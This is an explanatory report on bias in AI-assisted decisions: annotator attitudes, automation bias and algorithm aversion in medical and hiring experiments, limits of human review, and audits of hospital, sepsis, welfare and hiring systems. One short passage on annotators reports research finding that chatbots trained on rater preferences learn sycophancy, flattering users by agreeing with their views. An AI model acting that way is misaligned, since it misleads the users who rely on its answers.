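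Most of the bias came from the data, though Cowgill and colleagues' summary of the experiment doesn't split it into percentages. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased predictions, and one third of that improvement arose because they put in more effort. They worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. That third is the only fraction the summary reports, and it is easy to misread as the programmers' share of the bias. Because part of the benefit of better data came through the programmers, no percentage could fully separate the two causes. An account from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also attributes some of the bias to programmers but more to data.

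The engineers' gender, minority status and scores on an implicit association test, which infers unconscious associations from reaction times, made no detectable difference to how biased their programs were. The evidence is weak for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the group, or around 20 people. Two men's programs were more likely to make similar errors than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

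The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random error rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

These results don't clear people of responsibility for biased data. The researchers chose the sample, the target and the test, and at a company the developers or their managers would make those decisions. Because the target was an objectively scored test, no engineer could repeat the mistake of using a patient's costs as a proxy for need. Routine design decisions had a much larger effect in Simson and colleagues' census experiment. But that experiment ran every possible combination of decisions, whereas Cowgill and colleagues observed what engineers actually did, which probably covers a much narrower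 range.

### Annotators and the labels they assign

Many systems learn from labels that record people's opinions, so the choice of annotators, the people who assign the labels, affects what a system learns. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied this effect for systems that detect toxic posts, meaning hateful, abusive or offensive ones. They recruited 641 annotators in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each annotator rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The annotators then answered questions about their beliefs.

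Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the two measures shared about a third of their variation. More conservative annotators also tended to rate these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. Both groups were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on labels from such annotators would tend to let through abuse of Black people and remove their harmless posts.

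The annotators' race mattered less than their attitudes. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 on average and White annotators 3.59, and they did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. A company that balanced its annotators by race alone would miss most of the variation.

In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing research datasets, with six people per post, which is closer to how developers build a training set. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less toxic, but political leaning was no longer associated with the ratings. Sap and colleagues also found that scores for prejudiced posts from PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, agreed better with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. This is consistent with annotators' attitudes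 having influenced the product, although the comparison can't show how.

These findings are correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs. There is also no ground truth for offensiveness, so the results can't show which annotators were wrong. They do show that averaging ratings into a single label hides a decision about whose judgment counts.

Chatbot developers also rely on raters, whose judgments of answers guide part of the training. Tastes that raters share can bias this training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed pairs of answers that people had compared and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training on such preferences rewards flattery, a fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a chatbot update in 2025. A more varied pool of raters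 would not necessarily help if most people like being agreed with.

### Following wrong advice

Users can add to a system's errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept its output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Experiments with AI advice mostly test errors of commission, which researchers can provoke by inserting a wrong suggestion.

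Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), covered aviation, medicine and the military. It attributed the bias to people's limited attention, since checking a system that is usually right seems a poor use of it.

Dratsch and colleagues showed that the effect can be strong among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

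| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm compared with reading without suggestions. A product wrong in 30% of cases would also be a poor one. Still, the radiologists could see the mammograms, and even the most experienced group was wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

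Jabbour and colleagues tested how biased AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses, in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave pneumonia a high probability whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

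Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, the AI would lower accuracy overall if more than about 28% of its predictions were biased (4.4 ÷ 15.7). *From model failure to system harm* notes that the explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased advice. A marked area on an X-ray shows where the model found its evidence, but a clinician still has to judge whether that evidence is sound.

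Training in AI use does not prevent the effect either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About 70% consulted it. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was error-free.

Users may agree with a wrong AI suggestion because they followed it or because they made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated these possibilities. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, about half of them with an AI assistant that listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, the assistant ran without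 the doctors seeing its output. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The matches when the suggestion was hidden presumably occurred because the cases were misleading for people too.

Only the 17-point difference between the two groups could be automation bias, and it was not statistically significant. If the experiment had not included the hidden suggestions, readers might have blamed the AI for the whole 55.8%. The assistant helped overall, with the correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, although the unassisted doctors had neither the assistant nor reference works. The product ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes it.

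### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a simple algorithmic tool after seeing even minor mistakes and penalize it more harshly than they would a human adviser.

An experiment with 577 US adults tested how people react to errors by a newer kind of tool, which draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

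If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Participants undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable, and bid close to its value when it failed half the time. They may have distrusted the tool, doubted their own skill at writing its instructions, or disliked gambling. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference in the bids.

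Doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a chatbot running GPT-4, now an old model, alongside the usual reference sources. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual sources. The physicians with access may have distrusted the chatbot or not known how to question it, but the scores don't show which explanation is right.

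Automation bias is more likely when users are inexperienced and the output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which the odds of automation bias in the more senior group were about a tenth of those in the junior group. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable. A run of correct answers from the AI probably also encourages automation bias, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten.

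Aversion to an AI system is more likely after users have seen it fail, or when they think the decision calls for a judgment that a machine can't make. The same person may accept routine outputs with little scrutiny but overrule the system on a case they already have a view about.

### Chatbots alone and chatbots in use

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios from a set of ten to 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

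On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group. Users often left out details that the chatbot needed, and when it mentioned the right condition, they did not always include it in their answer.

This is closer to what Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias, in which developers test a system as if it ran alone. Automation bias and algorithm aversion do not quite describe it, because information was lost in both directions during the conversation. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, so the figures are already out of date. But the chatbots' medical knowledge was not the main obstacle, so a better score on a medical exam would not by itself show that the problem had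 gone away.

### Whether a human reviewer corrects the machine

Organizations often respond to concerns about biased systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly because of these concerns. Police forces rely on the same safeguard when an officer checks a face match, but it fails if the officer treats the match as proof.

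*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested the safeguard in hiring. The researchers paid 528 online participants in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Four candidates were qualified and had résumés of equal quality. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

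The first round had no AI recommendations, and the later rounds had simulated ones that were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the bias they measured in three real language models, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, were as follows.

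| Recommendations shown | Recommendations favoring White candidates | Participants' choices favoring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and softened extreme bias only slightly. HR Dive reported Wilson's comment that participants readily went along with the AI's bias unless it was obvious. Among participants who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them, extreme bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. These participants may have been watching only for the kind of bias they expected.

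The experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI. All four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could reasonably accept a recommendation to break the tie without ignoring evidence that a candidate was worse. Each participant also saw each type of recommendation only once, and a single set of recommendations can look sensible even if the system consistently favors one group. Case-by-case review has this problem in general, because bias is a pattern across cases.

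For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone. Another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

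The professionals mostly went their own way. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. It was costly, since most participants would have earned more by always accepting the advice. (Both systems had learned from these same applicants, which probably flattered them.)

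The biased advice still affected the outcome. Professionals who decided alone slightly favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. People can mostly ignore a system and still pass on its bias. For example, if a reviewer follows the AI in one case out of ten and otherwise chooses at random, the AI's preferred applicant is chosen 55% of the time (10% plus half of 90%). The random choices dilute the bias but don't cancel it, because they favor neither applicant.

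The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as strongly with AI as without it. Even with human review, the decisions therefore reflected both the reviewers' biases and the system's. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Some evidence suggests that people do correct AI errors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues moderated the most extreme recommendations. Clinicians in the trials by Jabbour and by Cusacovich did better with sound AI advice than without it, but this doesn't show that they corrected the AI's errors. To test that, researchers have to compare people using AI with the AI alone, and in the trials by Goh and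 by Bean, the AI alone did better.

Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on two rates. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 of 1,000 right. A reviewer who overturns 40 of the 100 wrong decisions seems useful. But if the same reviewer also overturns 5% of the right ones, that adds 45 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 105. In general, if the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of its errors and a share *w* of its correct decisions, review helps only if

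*c* × (1 − *a*) > *w* × *a*

To improve the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and at 99% accuracy, more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who improved an older system could therefore make a more accurate one worse. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A reviewer may still be worth having if they catch the most harmful errors, or if someone has to answer for the decision.

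### Attempts to improve the review

Because showing clinicians an explanation did little, researchers have tried telling users when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They used ChatGPT-5.1, a more recent model than those in most published trials, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes with the chatbot's recommendations available, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors.

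The treatment group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged across three models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received the flawed advice, so the trial measures the benefit of the cues, not how much automation bias the newer model causes. Qazi and colleagues also inserted the errors by hand. Other models may detect such errors more easily than a chatbot's natural mistakes, because they could make the same mistakes themselves.

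Wilson and colleagues found that participants who took an implicit association test before screening résumés chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was, and participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes, and a simpler reminder might work as well.

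Another approach is to stop showing the person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The combined judgments were more accurate than those of people who received AI advice. Separate judgments can't influence each other, so their agreement is evidence that they are correct. But an organization has to pay for the second person, and it gains little if the people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as they often did in Cusacovich's difficult cases.

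The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also said that in a conflict they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so a reviewer may notice discrimination and let it pass. *From model failure to system harm* cites research on oversight that concludes that a clinician's presence achieves little unless the clinician has the knowledge, mental capacity and authority to intervene, and a real opportunity to do so.

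### Vignettes and paid volunteers

All the experiments on users took place outside normal work. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and Wilson's volunteers earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes whichever candidates they chose. People with so little at stake may accept advice that they would question at work. But a tired doctor with patients waiting may check advice less than a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate automation bias.

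The error rate in these experiments is also unrealistically high. Researchers need many wrong suggestions to get a measurable result from a few dozen participants, so they make 30% or 50% of the suggestions wrong. A real product might be wrong once in 50 cases. If the explanation based on attention is right, rare errors are harder to catch because users have less reason to stay alert. Rare errors also do less damage in total. Multiplying the effect from a vignette study by a hospital's caseload would therefore misestimate both how often users miss an error and how much harm the errors do overall.

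Experiments that use written cases leave out much of the work. The 2026 breast imaging simulation described the scans in words, so its residents never had to interpret one. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, whereas someone who uses a system for a year either learns where it fails or stops looking for failures. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes trial designs for studying this longer use.

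Researchers can interview people who use these tools at work, but the results depend on what those people notice about themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study from November 2026, most of the trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany said that they made the decisions and treated chatbots as support. Most had seen chatbots invent information. Three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. The true number could be higher, because doctors can't report wrong answers they accepted without noticing. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who rated the recommendations as poor still changed their choices after seeing them.

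## Audits of systems in use

An audit examines what a system has produced in use, whereas experiments show how people respond to a system under controlled conditions. The auditor obtains the system's outputs, matches them with information about what was true in each case, and compares the errors between groups of people and between sites.

An audit can use outcomes, such as whether a patient later fell ill, or matched test cases, which are alike except for one feature. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example of the second method. Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and compared the callbacks. Because the researchers wrote the applications, they could make them equally appealing and attribute any gap in callbacks to the applicant's name. But invented applications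 don't show who really applies. Outcome data come from real people, but only those whose outcomes were recorded.

Auditors, like developers, make choices. They decide what counts as the correct answer, which groups to compare, whether to count patients or alerts, and whether to count single jobs or whole companies. Three of the four audits below gave a different result when researchers changed one of these choices.

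### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for a program of extra care. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm scored each patient from a year of insurance claims, without using race. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the program, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers could see the inputs, the scores and the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict, which is rare for a commercial system.

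The label was the patient's medical costs in the following year. The algorithm looked fair when judged by those costs, but not when judged by illness. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers found similar gaps in blood pressure and in blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

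Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This is an example of the wrong-target problem described earlier, and this type of product affected millions of people.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the gap with a simulation. They swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation involved no new label and no retraining, although people often describe the increase as the effect of changing the label, as *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) does.

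In a separate test of new labels, the researchers trained three models on the same records, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
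| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the share rose less than it did in the swap. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

The problem therefore came from the choice of cost as the label. That choice was defensible, because the program was partly meant to save money and insurers record costs reliably. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a hospital that consulted the comparison would have found no warning of the problem.

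The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build this label into a later version. This reduction is in the algorithm's predictions, and it would take a new audit to find out whether more Black patients then received care.

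### A sepsis warning tested at many hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released one such model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

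*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, much worse than the company had reported, while random guessing would give 0.5. Jercich wrote in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

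Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to a doctor. Epic's developers had also let the model use antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

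Researchers who compared the same model's performance at nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) also tested the model in two county emergency departments.

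These findings concern the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis and can be tuned on a hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

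| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same visits, the first had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But at least 74% of the second version's flags were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flag in Oregon was more likely to be correct because sepsis was over three times as common there. The thresholds also differed so much between hospitals that one using another's threshold could miss many of its cases or overwhelm its staff.

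The 60% figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour but had no blood count result by then, because the model can't produce reliable scores that early without one. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends partly on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from 198,494 visits with three official definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under the first definition, which found 5,832 cases, 0.85 under the second, which found 3,881, and 0.94 under the third, which found 2,366. The developers had used the first definition as the label, and under it the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept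 only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test. This test is a common early step when someone suspects sepsis, so the model was weaker in the period when a warning would help most.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. The usual method keeps one score for each hospital stay. If the patient develops sepsis, researchers take the highest score in a window just before it starts and ignore earlier false alarms. If not, they take the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays are often short, which leaves less time for a false alarm. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 31,951 stays in the Boston area and got an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they instead assessed the scores hour by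 hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after each one to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can mute a later correct one. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with a similar hour-by-hour method, and the difference may be because the hospitals in Tuttle's study had not tuned the model locally.

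Neither Wong, Currey and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues found much difference in accuracy between racial groups after accounting for the frequency of sepsis. Accuracy varied more with age. In the Boston data, the model missed 65% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. In patients over 69, it missed 33% and wrongly flagged 32%. With a single threshold for all ages, the errors therefore shift from mostly missed cases to mostly false alarms as patients get older.

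The repair helped but left many false alerts. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the option of local tuning at the same time, so the tests can't show which change mattered most. Many hospitals still use the first version, which is now their choice as much as Epic's. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations were using the second version and more than 100 were using the first.

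### A welfare model that failed after correction

Amsterdam built Smart Check to score welfare applications for the risk of fraud or error, so that staff could investigate the riskiest ones. Its developers tried to remove bias from the model before they used it on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, examined the project in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

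The developers found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. They reweighted the training records, giving some past cases more influence than others, until the gap in their tests shrank. The city then ran a pilot on new applications, in which the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also performed poorly at its main task, and the city ended the project.

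Correcting the model was sensible, but the developers could measure the effect only on past investigations. Staff had selected those cases because something looked suspicious, whereas the pilot covered ordinary new applicants. This distribution shift may not fully explain the reversal, and some of it could be chance because a short pilot contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. The developers' tests still did not predict how errors would be distributed across groups in use. The pilot revealed this before the city adopted the system, which is a good reason to run pilots.

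### Hiring tools that pass when the results are pooled

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from randomly chosen people in its database. The model scored applicants on how they played and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the rest without looking at their applications. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

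Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the company passed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the company's own published audits, which also combined all positions, showed no measurable bias.

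However, the rule applies to each job separately, because an employer hires for one job at a time. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants, or about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models for the failing positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have passed.

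In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how pooling can hide such gaps. She imagined a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The numbers below are invented to fit her example.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
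|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 500 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.91 |

The finance job fails the rule, but the total passes.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap even when the model for every job disadvantages the same group. Suppose the model for an easy job recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants, and the model for a hard job recommends 40% and 30%. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both jobs, so both fail. If White applicants divide evenly between the jobs, their overall rate is 60%. If nine in ten Black applicants apply for the easy job and the rest for the hard one, their overall rate is 57%. The pooled ratio is then 0.95, because a larger share of Black applicants applied for the job with the higher recommendation rates.

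In the real data, only 0.5% of positions failed for White applicants, so the total can't have passed mainly because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted the few with large ones.

These figures depend on applicants reporting their race, and about 60% did not. Bommasani and colleagues expect the true number of affected applications to be higher, partly because they could not test positions where too few applicants reported it. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. A failed ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

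At least two human choices matter here. Employers chose which employees the models should treat as good examples, and the vendor chose to report fairness across all positions together. It's less clear which choice created the gaps. Pymetrics said it removed bias from each model before release, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had built this constraint into the seven models they inspected. Perhaps the people who later applied differed from those the company tested the models on, as may have happened in Amsterdam. The researchers could not check this because they could not see how pymetrics had developed its models.

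Nobody has tested a way to fix the models, and measuring each position separately would improve only the audit. The rates may not apply to current products, because another company bought pymetrics in August 2022 and tools that read résumés may behave differently from games. Pooling positions would have the same mathematical effect in an audit of any of these tools.

### Whether people would have decided better

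An audit can show that a system is flawed without showing that people would do better in its place. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case that people may do worse. It examines how judges in New York City decide which defendants to jail before trial, mainly by predicting who would fail to return to court. In a simulation, using a model to rank defendants by risk could have cut crime, measured chiefly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Such gains were possible in the simulation while also reducing racial disparities.

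Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both that study and the hospital audit, argued in *The New York Times* in 2019 that biased algorithms are also easier to fix than biased people. A researcher can rerun a program with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes. A judge or manager may not know why they made a decision, and retraining thousands of them is difficult.

The hospital audit is a partial test, because Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the program with those other rules would have chosen. Each rule in the table selects the same number of people, 1.3% of the sample.

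| How patients enter the program | Black patients enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment, with doctors deciding | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Doctors enrolled only slightly more Black patients than random selection would have, so they corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Selecting patients by predicted cost, the flawed target, would have produced a sicker group than the doctors chose, but with fewer Black patients. Selecting by predicted health would have done better on both measures. However, actual enrollment also depended on eligibility rules and other factors the simulations left out. The doctors had also seen the algorithm's scores, so the comparison doesn't show whom they would have chosen on their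 own.

The second Epic sepsis model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered relevant tests or treatment, depending on the site. This supports using the model, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the extra time saved lives, or what other work staff missed while answering false alerts.

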